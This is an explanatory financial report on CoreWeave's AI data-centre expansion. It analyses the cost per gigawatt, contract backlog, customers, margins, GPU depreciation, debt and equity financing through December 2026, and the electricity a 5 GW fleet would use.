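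Forecast spending per gigawatt has held steady during 2026. In February, CoreWeave forecast $30 billion to $35 billion of spending and about 0.85 GW of new power, which also works out to $38 billion per gigawatt. The spending forecast has risen since then because CoreWeave expects to open more capacity.

But the ratio was lower in 2025, when CoreWeave spent $14.9 billion and added 0.49 GW, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips probably explain some of the increase. Timing also contributed, since some of the spending on halls added in late 2025 fell in 2026. The effect was extreme in the third quarter of 2026, when CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion but added only about 200 MW, largely because it was still equipping space that had opened in June.

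Combining the two years evens out some of this. CoreWeave will have spent about $53 billion and added about 1.5 GW, an average of $35.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, it would need about $110 billion to reach 5 GW and $220 billion to reach 8 GW.

### The full cost, including buildings and power equipment

On Nvidia's August 2025 results call, Jensen Huang estimated that a 1 GW AI factory costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion of that. The remaining $15 billion to $25 billion pays for land, the building, power equipment, cooling and computing hardware from other suppliers.

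Merlin plans to spend €2.4 billion on 274 MW in Spain and Portugal, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt for the building side alone. Power and cooling equipment usually accounts for more of that cost than the walls and roof. Adding Merlin's $10 billion to CoreWeave's $38 billion gives $48 billion per gigawatt, close to the bottom of Huang's range.

| Estimate | From 1.85 GW to 5 GW | From 1.85 GW to 8 GW |
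|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's own spending, at $38 billion per GW | $120 billion | $235 billion |
| Full cost, at $50 billion to $60 billion per GW | $160 billion to $190 billion | $310 billion to $370 billion |

The gap exists mainly because CoreWeave leases most of its buildings, and rent doesn't count as capital expenditure. CoreWeave still owes that rent, and the lease liabilities on its balance sheet grew from $8.2 billion to $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those figures cover only leases that have already started. If CoreWeave builds more sites itself, its own cost per gigawatt will move toward the full cost.

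Spending on future sites also makes the comparison less clear. CoreWeave has to pay for much of the equipment for those sites before it counts as capital expenditure, so in a year of fast growth the company can need more cash than its reported capital expenditure.

Price changes could alter either estimate considerably. Huang gave his range before Rubin systems went on sale, and CoreWeave told investors in August 2026 that it was passing higher component prices on to customers. A gigawatt of newer chips will probably cost more, though it should also do much more computing.

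### How take-or-pay contracts work

Under a take-or-pay contract, an AI laboratory that reserves 10,000 GPUs for five years pays for all of them, even if it later needs only 6,000. Intrator said in February that a hyperscaler signing for five years pays a fixed price for the whole term, and that contracts with smaller businesses run for similar periods.

The fixed price protects CoreWeave if rents fall, but if rents rise, the company can charge more only through renewals or new contracts.

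The contract also doesn't protect CoreWeave from every loss. A customer owes nothing for computing that CoreWeave fails to deliver, and a bankrupt customer may not pay at all. CoreWeave warns in its filing, quoted in *Primary documents*, that private and early-stage customers, such as OpenAI, may carry a higher risk of insolvency.

The revenue backlog is the total that customers have committed to pay under these contracts. It nearly doubled from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026. Part of it is CoreWeave's own estimate, because it includes amounts the company expects to earn under committed contracts as well as the obligations it must report under accounting rules.

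The backlog grew unevenly, reaching $99.4 billion at the end of March and about $104 billion at the end of June, then rising another $28.5 billion over the summer. Customers appear to have signed about $35 billion of new business in the first quarter, $7 billion in the second and $32 billion in the third, based on the change in backlog plus the revenue CoreWeave earned in each period. More than $25 billion of the third-quarter total came in the first six weeks. One or two large customers can therefore make a quarter look very strong or very weak.

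### The main customers

Meta has made the largest publicly known commitments. Its 2025 agreement is worth up to $14.2 billion over six years, according to Parameter's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Stock Drops as Third Quarter Beat Can't Offset Weak Outlook* (2025). CoreWeave executives said on the *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Meta added a $21 billion agreement in spring 2026. That deal equaled almost two-thirds of the quarter's increase in backlog.

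| Customer | Known commitments | Contract length |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Up to $14.2 billion, plus $21 billion and smaller orders | Six years for the $14.2 billion |
| OpenAI | Up to $11.9 billion, plus expansions of up to $4 billion and $6.5 billion | Through October 2030 for the $11.9 billion |
| Microsoft | No public total; about 67 percent of 2025 revenue | No public figure for the whole relationship |
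| Anthropic | No public total | Several years |

Meta's two large agreements total $35.2 billion, about 27 percent of the September 2026 backlog. OpenAI's commitments total about $22.4 billion, or 17 percent. These shares are approximate because CoreWeave has already earned some of the money and several of the amounts are maximums.

Microsoft accounts for a larger share of CoreWeave's past revenue than of its future contracts. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for about 85 percent of the backlog. By the end of September, CoreWeave (2025) told investors, no customer accounted for more than 35 percent. Customers' shares of revenue change more slowly because a new contract enters the backlog when the customer signs but may earn nothing for a year or more. Microsoft's share of revenue should fall as CoreWeave delivers the Meta and OpenAI orders.

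CoreWeave is also signing customers outside the AI industry. The construction equipment maker Caterpillar plans to train models for autonomous machines on Vera Rubin systems, and the trading firms Flow Traders and IMC rent computing for their own models. CoreWeave says the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million grew by nearly 150 percent in 2025. But a trading firm's contract would have to be very large to be significant next to a $21 billion order from Meta.

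The wider mix of customers makes CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft, but it offers less protection against a slump in AI, when Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic would all have reason to cut their orders at once. Meta and Microsoft could still pay with revenue from their other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI revenue and outside investors.

### How much of the target the backlog could fill

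CoreWeave expects to end 2026 earning a little over $10 billion a year from each gigawatt. At that rate, a five-year contract for a full gigawatt would be worth about $50 billion, and the $132.5 billion backlog would fill roughly 2.65 GW, or 53 percent of 5 GW and 33 percent of 8 GW.

Chokshi's May estimate of about 2 GW supports this figure, because the latest reported backlog was then $99.4 billion, which also works out to about $50 billion per gigawatt. The capacity under contract could be higher, because some older contracts have only two or three years left, so each dollar of backlog covers more capacity for less time. It could also be lower, because customers who signed in 2026 are paying more for each GPU.

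CoreWeave had 4.6 GW of contracted power at the end of September, so it had probably secured about 2 GW that it had no customers for yet. Agrawal's statement that CoreWeave does not build speculatively referred to its 2026 capital expenditure, which is mostly chips. But CoreWeave takes a risk on land and buildings, since it signs leases years before it sells all the computing. The risk looks manageable while customers compete for every GPU. CoreWeave can hold off on buying chips for an empty hall, but it would find the rent much harder to avoid.

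Filling 8 GW for five years would take about $400 billion of contracts at 2026 prices, so CoreWeave would have to sign roughly another $270 billion, twice its present backlog. It will also need renewals to keep its older sites in use in 2030, when OpenAI's first commitment ends in October and many five-year contracts that started in 2025 expire.

### What one contract earns

A contract's contribution margin is the share of its revenue left after subtracting the costs of delivering the computing, including depreciation, but not company overheads or interest. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over the years the company expects to use it, which is six years for CoreWeave's servers.

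Agrawal said in February that mature contracts earn contribution margins of about 25 percent. Before depreciation, their margins are in the 70s. Depreciation therefore takes about half the revenue from a mature contract, and rent, electricity and staff take about a quarter. Across CoreWeave as a whole, depreciation and amortization came to a similar 55 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

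The table applies these proportions to a contract for 1 GW and assumes that running the site costs $2.5 billion a year. Rent would be about $1.2 billion of that on the terms of OpenAI's Ohio leases, leaving $1.3 billion for electricity, staff and repairs.

| | $30 billion of equipment, $10 billion yearly revenue | $38 billion of equipment, $10 billion yearly revenue | $38 billion of equipment, $12 billion yearly revenue |
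|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly running costs | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly depreciation over six years | $5 billion | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Yearly contribution | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Contribution margin | 25% | 12% | 26% |
| Cash left after five years, before interest and tax | $7.5 billion | –$0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

The first column uses CoreWeave's 2025 cost per gigawatt and gives almost exactly the margin that Agrawal described. With the 2026 cost and the same revenue, the margin falls by half and the contract doesn't quite cover the cost of the equipment in five years. CoreWeave would need about 20 percent more revenue per gigawatt to restore the original margin.

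The middle column is probably too pessimistic. The $10 billion figure is CoreWeave's expected revenue divided by all its active power, including new halls that are not yet earning, so a fully running gigawatt must bring in more. CoreWeave also expects the contracts it signed in the second quarter of 2026 to have contribution margins 5 to 10 percentage points above those of recent quarters, though it can't prove this until the sites are running.

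Storage, software and other services can raise the margin too, because they earn more profit per dollar of sales than GPU rental does. By mid-2026 they were bringing in more than $400 million a year, but this was only about 4 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, so GPU contracts still largely determine whether the buildout is profitable.

Even in the last column, the five-year contract leaves little after interest. If CoreWeave borrowed the full $38 billion at about 7 percent and repaid it evenly over five years, interest would take roughly $7 billion of the $9.5 billion, leaving about $2.5 billion for overheads and tax. Renting the same GPUs for a sixth year at half the original price would bring in another $3.5 billion after running costs. Much of the profit on a contract therefore depends on what the chips can earn after it ends.

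### How long GPUs keep earning

Critics think six years is too long. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the largest cloud companies in November 2025 of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He pointed out that Nvidia releases new products much more often than the companies' schedules assume chips need replacing. Amazon had already shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

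The choice of useful life greatly affects reported profits. In the last column of the table, a five-year life would reduce the contribution margin from 26 to 16 percent, and a four-year life would reduce it to zero. A shorter life would not change the cash CoreWeave receives during the contract, because the customer has agreed to pay a fixed price for five years even if newer chips come out. For contracted GPUs, the dispute is therefore mainly about the sixth year and later.

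A GPU can become uneconomic long before it breaks because, when power is scarce, it occupies electrical capacity that a new chip could use to do more work. But the old chip is already paid for, while its replacement would cost billions of dollars per gigawatt. Based on the figures in the last column, new chips bring in $12 billion a year and cost $6.3 billion a year in depreciation, so CoreWeave would gain from replacing the old ones only once their annual revenue fell below about $5.7 billion, a little under half of what new chips earn. The cost of refitting an air-cooled hall with liquid cooling would lower that threshold further.

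So far, CoreWeave's rental prices support the longer life. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and CoreWeave reported that its average A100 price rose during 2025. The average H100 price in the last quarter of 2025 was within 10 percent of its level at the start of the year. CoreWeave was also finding new customers for these chips before the old contracts ended. A company that wants to run a modest model cheaply doesn't always need the newest GPU.

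### Are the 2026 prices a fair test?

Prices rose much faster in 2026. In July, CoreWeave raised prices across its products by about 25 percent, and at one point older chips were renting for 30 to 50 percent more than a quarter earlier. Intrator told investors in August that earlier generations of chips cost at least as much as they had years before. He expected demand to exceed supply for years.

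Skeptics reply that these prices reflect a shortage. A customer who can't get a Blackwell or Rubin system may pay a high price for an H100, but would have less reason to if newer chips were easy to rent. Older GPUs would then probably lose value first, because they use more electricity for the same work. Even if customers stay with CoreWeave after the shortage, as Vellante's interviews suggest some would, they may not keep paying 2026 prices for its oldest chips.

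The rental record is good evidence that GPUs can work and find customers for about six years, but weaker evidence of what they will earn in 2031, partly because CoreWeave's older fleet is small. The company had 360 MW running at the end of 2024 and will have added about four times as much during 2025 and 2026. The first contracts on most of that newer capacity will end around 2030 and 2031, when CoreWeave also hopes to be filling the last of its 8 GW.

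## How is CoreWeave paying for it, and can it continue?

CoreWeave pays for most of its equipment with borrowed money. In the third quarter of 2026, its business brought in about $2 billion in cash, while it spent $9.4 billion on equipment. Many of its loans are tied to particular customers, whose payments go toward repaying the loans. Lenders were still eager to make such loans in December. CoreWeave also sold bonds backed only by its own promise to pay. Borrowing this way became too expensive in the autumn, when yields on some of the bonds passed 16 percent.

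The company has since lined up about $9.5 billion from lenders, customers and shareholders to help deliver its existing contracts through 2027. It still has to find most of the money for 5 GW or 8 GW.

### How a delayed-draw term loan works

CoreWeave borrows mainly through delayed-draw term loans, which lenders agree to in advance and normally pay out in stages. After a customer signs a take-or-pay contract, CoreWeave sets up a separate company to borrow the money. That company pledges to the lenders both the contract and the chips that will be used to fulfill it.

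The borrowing company draws the money as equipment arrives, so it doesn't pay full interest on billions of dollars that it can't use yet. Once the computers are working, the customer's payments go into an account for that deal. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of seven CoreWeave loan agreements, found that each deal's cash goes first to its own loan. The parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., receives what is left. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips.

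These loans usually don't cover the full cost, so CoreWeave has to find the rest elsewhere. As of March 2026, they had financed roughly 90 percent of the capital spending on its contracts, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Details Expansion Financing, Power Constraints and NVIDIA Growth Plans at Conference*. In November, the company put the share at 70 to 100 percent.

The interest rate matters a great deal. Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract for 100 MW and pays $1.2 billion a year. Running the site costs $250 million a year, which leaves $950 million a year, and the equipment costs $3.8 billion. This is the $12 billion contract example above, scaled down to a tenth. Lenders provide 90 percent of the equipment cost, or $3.42 billion, and CoreWeave repays them in equal yearly amounts over five years.

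| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment | Left for CoreWeave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $835 million | $115 million |
| 9% | $880 million | $70 million |
| 16% | $1,045 million | –$95 million |

At 7 percent interest, CoreWeave recovers the $380 million it put in and has almost $200 million left for overheads and tax. At 9 percent, it recovers only $350 million, so it has to rent out the chips for a sixth year to make a profit. At 16 percent, the customer's payments don't cover the loan.

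### What lenders charged in 2026

In March 2026, CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan, reportedly backed by contracts with Meta. Converge Digest reported that it was the first loan secured by GPUs to receive an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated it A3 and DBRS A (low). CoreWeave could draw about $7.5 billion at first and the rest later.

The loan is non-recourse, so if the deal fails, the lenders can take the chips and the contract but have no claim on the parent company's other assets. Interest on part of the loan is 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a US benchmark rate, and another part has a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent.

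| Loan | Size | Interest above SOFR | Rating | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | A3 / A (low) | Meta (reported) |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | – | Two large customers without investment-grade ratings |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | AI, financial and technology companies |
| December 2026 (terms set) | Up to $4.35 billion | 3.00 points | A-minus expected | Meta |

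The customer's credit largely explains these differences. Lenders charged twice the March margin on the May loan because they were relying on riskier customers. Still, CoreWeave reported that demand for the May loan was strong enough to cut the rate by half a percentage point during the sale.

The August loan was riskier in another way. It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign that lenders trust Nvidia's chips to hold their value. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, pointed to the two-year gap, during which CoreWeave has to renew the contracts or find new customers. Lenders accepted that risk but charged the highest margin of the four loans. The customers reportedly included Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River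 Trading (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026).

Most of CoreWeave's debt doesn't protect the parent company the way the March loan does. At the end of September 2026, only about $5.3 billion was non-recourse. The parent company was liable for the other $41.6 billion, even where it expected a customer's payments to cover the loan.

### Bonds, convertible notes, supplier credit and shares

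The parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., has to fund whatever the contract-backed loans don't cover, including its share of the equipment and the interest on its bonds. It has raised much of this money through unsecured debt, meaning debt with no particular assets pledged. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, it issued $1.75 billion of notes due in 2031 that pay 9 percent a year (CoreWeave, 2025).

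Bondholders want more interest than the lenders on a Meta contract because bondholders have a weaker claim. The contract's cash and chips go to its own lenders first, and bondholders depend on what reaches the parent company. Shareholders come after both, as Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* when comparing the two rates.

Convertible notes are also loans to the parent, but the holder can exchange them for shares under set terms. Investors accept a lower interest rate because they can profit if the stock rises. CoreWeave launched a $3 billion sale in September 2026, according to KSL's *CoreWeave launches $3 billion convertible debt sale*, and raised about $4.2 billion from convertibles over the quarter. It also spent $566 million on options that would limit dilution for existing shareholders if its stock rose above about $98. By early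 December the stock traded at about half that price.

Equipment suppliers can also lend, by delivering servers now and accepting payment over time. This gets machines into a data center without a bank loan, but the parent company owes the money and may have to pay before the customer's contract has brought in much cash. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62 percent of the principal CoreWeave owes in 2027 lies outside the loans that are backed and directly repaid by customers' contracts.

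Selling new shares creates no debt, but it reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company, and the lower the share price, the more shares CoreWeave must sell to raise the same amount. During the third quarter, it set up a program to sell up to 35 million shares. Selling all of them would raise about $3.8 billion at the $109 a share that Jane Street paid in April, but less than $1.7 billion at the early December price of about $48.

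CoreWeave used several of these sources heavily in 2026. It raised more than $30 billion of debt and equity between January and 10 August. In its second-quarter results, it reported raising more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and convertible notes, so losing access to affordable bond financing was a serious problem.

### The third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's operations produced $1.975 billion of cash in the third quarter, Global Data Center Hub reported. The company spent $9.441 billion on equipment, leaving a gap of almost $7.5 billion. The gap was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $5.7 billion in the second.

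Even the $1.975 billion depended on customers paying early. During the quarter, they paid $2.127 billion more in advance than CoreWeave earned from earlier advances. Without that increase, operations would have used slightly more cash than they brought in, partly because the amount other customers owed CoreWeave rose by $1.741 billion. That money should arrive later, so the shortfall makes the underlying business look somewhat weaker than it is.

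CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, at an average cost of 7.9 percent. Its interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, up from $310 million a year earlier. In its quarterly regulatory filing, the company attributed the increase mainly to larger borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

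Adjusted operating income, the company's measure of profit before interest, tax and share-based pay, was $379 million, less than half of its interest expense. Under standard accounting rules, operating income was $207 million and the net loss was $709 million.

The shortfall looks less alarming next to the quarters before and after it. The second-quarter income in this table is based on CoreWeave's 5 percent margin, and the fourth-quarter income is implied by its full-year forecast.

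| 2026 | Interest | Adjusted operating income | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $640 million | About $130 million | About $510 million |
| Third quarter | $846 million | $379 million | $467 million |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion | $747 million to $847 million | About $200 million to $400 million |

Interest is still growing fast, but operating income is growing faster. If CoreWeave meets its forecast, the ratio of interest to operating income will fall from about 5 in the second quarter to about 1.4 in the fourth. Higher rental prices account for some of this improvement, so it could reverse if the chip shortage ends.

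### Credit tightens in the autumn

In the month before CoreWeave published those results on 10 November, its shares fell more than 40 percent. Wheatley reported that investors were selling stocks linked to AI infrastructure because they feared rising interest rates would make capital harder to raise. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds rose above 16 percent.

A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying it at the current price and holding it until the company repays it, so the yield rises when the price falls. A five-year bond paying 9 percent, for instance, would yield 16 percent if it sold for about 77 cents on the dollar. The fall in price did not raise the interest CoreWeave pays on its existing fixed-rate bonds, but investors would want a return close to 16 percent to buy a new one.

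The squeeze affected CoreWeave's borrowing much less when a strong customer's contract backed the loan, as the two Meta loans show. CoreWeave will pay 3 percentage points over the benchmark on the December loan, up from 2.25 on the March loan. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out the increase, which shows that even these lenders became more cautious. But the 0.75-point increase is small next to the rise in the bond yields. Investors had become much more worried about CoreWeave than about Meta's ability to pay.

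On the November results call, Intrator said CoreWeave would not use the unsecured debt market "at current yields", and added, "Nor do we need to." Agrawal said the company did not intend to issue more parent-level unsecured debt at those yields through 2027. Neither ruled out returning to the bond market if yields fall.

### The replacement plan

CoreWeave plans to get most of its money through 2027 from customer prepayments, contract-backed loans, equipment suppliers and its own cash flow. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after the call, all from signed contracts. At the third quarter's rate, that would cover the gap between operating cash and equipment spending for a little more than one quarter.

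Customers have good reason to pay early when computing is scarce, because their money can help CoreWeave get their equipment sooner. They prepaid on 70 percent of the company's deals in 2026, sometimes for the full value of the contract. More than $3 billion of the expected $9 billion relates to equipment that is already running. That money cannot speed up the customer's own delivery, but CoreWeave can spend it on other sites.

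Prepayments are a cheap source of funding, but they reduce what CoreWeave will receive later. A customer that pays $1 billion of a $5 billion contract in advance has only $4 billion left to pay. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* that some lenders deduct prepayments when they calculate what a contract is worth as security, so CoreWeave can't also use the prepaid money to support a loan from those lenders. It may also have to return some prepayments if the contracts become cancellable.

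Alongside the prepayments, CoreWeave planned a new contract-backed loan to pay for more than 90 percent of the equipment at one project. The company expected the loan to have an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent, about half what CoreWeave's bonds were yielding, Dina reported. The company did not say how much it expected from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

Dina reported that Agrawal expected CoreWeave to raise less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027. Agrawal had also ruled out unsecured debt at current yields, so he may have meant the figure to include new shares.

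The estimate is plausible if lenders remain generous. CoreWeave should add about 1.25 GW of active power in 2027, which would cost roughly $48 billion at 2026 prices. If loans cover 90 percent of that, the company has to find about $5 billion elsewhere, rising to about $14 billion if they cover only 70 percent, the lowest figure in its own range. Prepayments could supply part of the $14 billion, but raising the rest from shareholders would be difficult after the stock's steep fall.

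### What CoreWeave had arranged by 7 December

CoreWeave had set the terms of the new loan by 4 December but had not closed it by 7 December. Investors placed over $10 billion of orders, more than twice the amount available, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) put orders at over $8 billion. The demand let CoreWeave cut the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point from the level first discussed. Lenders will pay 98.75 cents for each dollar CoreWeave has to repay, so the loan will cost slightly more than its stated rate.

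The 金融界 report describes the loan as completed, but CoreWeave wrote in a prospectus of 7 December that it was "currently in the process of entering into" the loan (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*). The loan is non-recourse, and its security includes chips, the Meta contract and the agreement for a site in Dalton, Georgia. Lenders will provide the full amount at closing and put part of it in escrow, unlike in a standard delayed-draw loan.

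Interest on the full $4.35 billion would be about $300 million a year at roughly 7 percent, and nearly $700 million a year at 16 percent.

On 7 December, CoreWeave also announced that it was selling $3 billion of stock and warrants to Jane Street, a trading firm. Jane Street would pay $60 each for 7 million shares and 43 million pre-funded warrants, according to *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026). The buyer of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the whole price of a share upfront and can collect the share later. Together, the shares and warrants equal about 9 percent of the shares CoreWeave had outstanding in April.

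CoreWeave described the $60 price as a 25 percent premium over the last closing price of about $48. But Jane Street also received 50 million ordinary warrants, which let it buy more shares at $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors valued each warrant at $18 to $32 using a standard option model. On that estimate, Jane Street paid only $28 to $42 per share excluding the warrants, which is less than the market price. The estimate depends on how volatile the stock will be, but the stock recently lost 40 percent in a month, so it could easily be volatile enough for that conclusion to hold.

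Jane Street also has a $6 billion contract for CoreWeave's computing, so it has more reason than an ordinary investor to help CoreWeave. Nvidia has likewise invested in a company it does business with, but Jane Street earns its money by trading and doesn't depend on CoreWeave's purchases for revenue.

| Source | Amount | Position on 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Loan on the Meta contract | Up to $4.35 billion | Terms set, not yet closed |
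| Jane Street's shares and warrants | $3 billion | Price agreed |
| Shares sold on the market | About $650 million | Raised during the quarter |
| Prepayment from a new customer | More than $1.5 billion | Expected |

These add up to the $9.5 billion CoreWeave announced. The prepayment may be on top of the $9 billion forecast in November, because that forecast covered contracts customers had already signed and the prepayment comes from a new customer.

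Stanciuc reported that CoreWeave now considers its existing backlog funded through 2027. According to 金融界's *Jane Street再向CoreWeave(CRWV.US)注资30亿美元 助力明年底前订单交付* (2026), the company said only that it has enough money for the parent-level costs of delivering that backlog through the end of 2027. It may therefore still need new contract-backed loans for the equipment. The statement also doesn't cover future contracts or work after 2027. CoreWeave's shares were down more than 10 percent before the market opened that day, but the loss shrank to 2 percent after the news.

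### Will the contracts repay the debt?

Critics argue that CoreWeave is borrowing faster than it can afford because its interest exceeds its operating profit. One analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". The company answers that each large loan is backed by a signed customer contract, and that the customer's payments will repay the loan.

The critics' comparison is accurate, but fast growth makes it look worse. Interest on each loan is highest at the start, before CoreWeave has repaid much of the principal. In the 100 MW example, interest at 7 percent is about $240 million in the first year and $55 million in the fifth. A contract that earns $220 million a year after running costs and depreciation would make a small loss after interest in the first year and a profit in later years. CoreWeave has so many new contracts that these early losses have a large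 effect on its accounts.

Adjusted operating income also leaves out a lot of the cash CoreWeave earns, because it subtracts depreciation, which isn't a cash payment. If depreciation was about 55 percent of revenue in the third quarter, as it was in the first, it came to roughly $2 billion. In that case, CoreWeave earned about $2.4 billion before depreciation, nearly three times its interest.

CoreWeave can't use all of that cash to pay interest, because it also has to repay the loans while the chips are still useful. Depreciation is therefore a rough guide to how much principal it should be repaying. Its earnings can cover the interest today, but they are far too small to cover repayments and the new equipment as well.

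The company's argument also depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing on time. Cape Fear Advisors lists delay first among the ways a deal can fail, citing OpenAI's contract as an example. Under one loan, CoreWeave's repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer contract weakens. Another agreement has a cash trap linked to OpenAI. A cash trap lets lenders keep a deal's surplus cash when certain warning signs appear, so the parent company could lose income before the customer misses a payment.

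The company's case is strong for customers that can pay and sites that open on time. It is weak for late sites, customers such as OpenAI, and the years after a contract ends. Lenders seem to agree, since they charged much more for the May and August loans than for the Meta ones.

### What 5 GW and 8 GW would require

The share of CoreWeave's future spending that lenders will finance determines how much the company has to raise in other ways.

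| | 5 GW | 8 GW |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's spending after 2026 | $120 billion | $235 billion |
| Loans, if they cover 90 percent | $108 billion | $212 billion |
| Other money needed in that case | $12 billion | $24 billion |
| Other money needed if loans cover 70 percent | $36 billion | $70 billion |

At $48 a share, CoreWeave was worth roughly $26 billion, based on its April share count. Even with generous loans, it would need almost that much from other sources to build 8 GW. If loans covered 70 percent of the cost, the remainder would be more than two and a half times the company's market value, and CoreWeave could not plausibly raise most of it by selling stock at the December price. Customers would have to prepay on a much larger scale, or Nvidia and other suppliers would have to provide more credit.

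CoreWeave could also use surplus cash from active contracts. At 7 percent interest, the example above leaves about $1.15 billion a year for each gigawatt. If all 1.85 GW expected at the end of 2026 earned that much, CoreWeave would have about $2.1 billion a year before overheads, tax and interest on its bonds. Its 10 percent share of the equipment would require about $3 billion a year to reach 5 GW by the end of 2030, or nearly $6 billion a year to reach 8 GW. Early on, the surplus could cover a good part of that share for 5 GW, but only about a third of it for 8 GW. The surplus would grow as more sites opened.

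Lenders would also have to lend more. The four contract-backed loans of 2026 total about $18.6 billion. Over four years, the 5 GW plan would need an average of about $27 billion a year at 90 percent coverage, roughly one and a half times as much. The 8 GW plan would need about $53 billion a year, nearly three times as much. Strong demand for the December loan makes $27 billion a year believable, but that loan was backed by Meta's contract. CoreWeave would need many more customers as creditworthy as Meta, or lenders willing to take much more risk on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

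Rental prices matter for both targets. In November, CoreWeave raised its forecast for annualized revenue at the end of 2026 to between $20 billion and $21 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. If new contracts bring in $12 billion per gigawatt a year, they can repay loans at 7 percent and leave some money for the next site. At $10 billion, the 100 MW example would have $750 million a year to meet loan payments of $835 million, and more borrowing would increase the shortfall.

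The critics could therefore be right about 8 GW even if CoreWeave never defaults, because lower prices or smaller loans could make it stop ordering chips for sites that have no customers yet. The company can withstand a few more setbacks on the way to 5 GW, because it needs about half as much new money and can wait longer for the bond market to recover.

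## How much electricity would 5 gigawatts of data centers use?

Data centers with 5 GW of capacity would probably use about 31 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or about 37 TWh if the 5 GW counts only the computers. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. The lower figure is about 0.7 percent of the electricity the United States used in 2025.

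### The comparison to five nuclear reactors

Journalists often express the power needs of planned data centers in nuclear reactors, at one reactor per gigawatt. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI and Nvidia’s $100B AI plan*, wrote that the 10 GW plan the two companies announced in September 2025 would need "power equal to 10 nuclear reactors". By the same conversion, CoreWeave's 5 GW would equal five reactors.

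Five gigawatts is about the capacity of five large nuclear reactors. Most of the sites will use whatever mix of electricity the local grid carries, which may include little or no nuclear power. New large reactors are very unlikely to be ready by 2030, since the last two that American utilities completed, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, each took about a decade to build.

The comparison is less exact for energy. American reactors produce about 92 percent of their maximum output over a year, mainly because they shut down for refueling. Five 1 GW reactors would produce about 40 TWh a year. At 31 TWh a year, CoreWeave's sites would use the output of slightly fewer than four such reactors.

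### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia buys $2B worth of CoreWeave’s stock to accelerate AI factory buildout* (2026) compared 5 GW with the yearly electricity use of about 4 million American households. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave Amid Data Center Project* traces this comparison to a CNBC report that used data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The comparison is between power, a rate of energy use, and the total energy households use in a year.

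To convert one into the other, multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the average load, the share of its capacity that a site uses on average:

Annual energy = capacity × 8,760 hours × average load

At full load, 5 GW of data centers would use 43.8 TWh a year. Divided among 4 million households, that is 10,950 kWh each, close to the American average. The comparison to 4 million households is therefore correct only if every data center runs at full power all year. At 70 percent load, the sites would use as much electricity as 2.8 million households.

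### How hard AI data centers run

No data center uses its full capacity all the time. Operators keep some power in reserve, customers' workloads rise and fall, and servers rarely draw their full rated power.

Latif and colleagues tested the last of these in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. They trained AI models on a server that had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and a manufacturer's power rating of 10.2 kW. Even with the GPUs almost fully busy, the server drew at most about 8.4 kW, or 82 percent of its rating.

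Suppose CoreWeave plans its sites around manufacturers' power ratings and its servers are busy 85 percent of the time. If a busy server draws 82 percent of its rated power and an idle one draws 20 percent, the average load is about 73 percent of the rated power. The 85 and 20 percent figures are assumptions, but the result supports 70 percent as a reasonable estimate for a well-used site.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumed a lower average utilization, 50 percent, to convert their 2024 forecast for all American data centers from energy into power. That average covers many ordinary data centers, whose servers are often lightly used. AI sites should run closer to capacity because their equipment is expensive and take-or-pay contracts give CoreWeave's customers a reason to use the GPUs they reserve.

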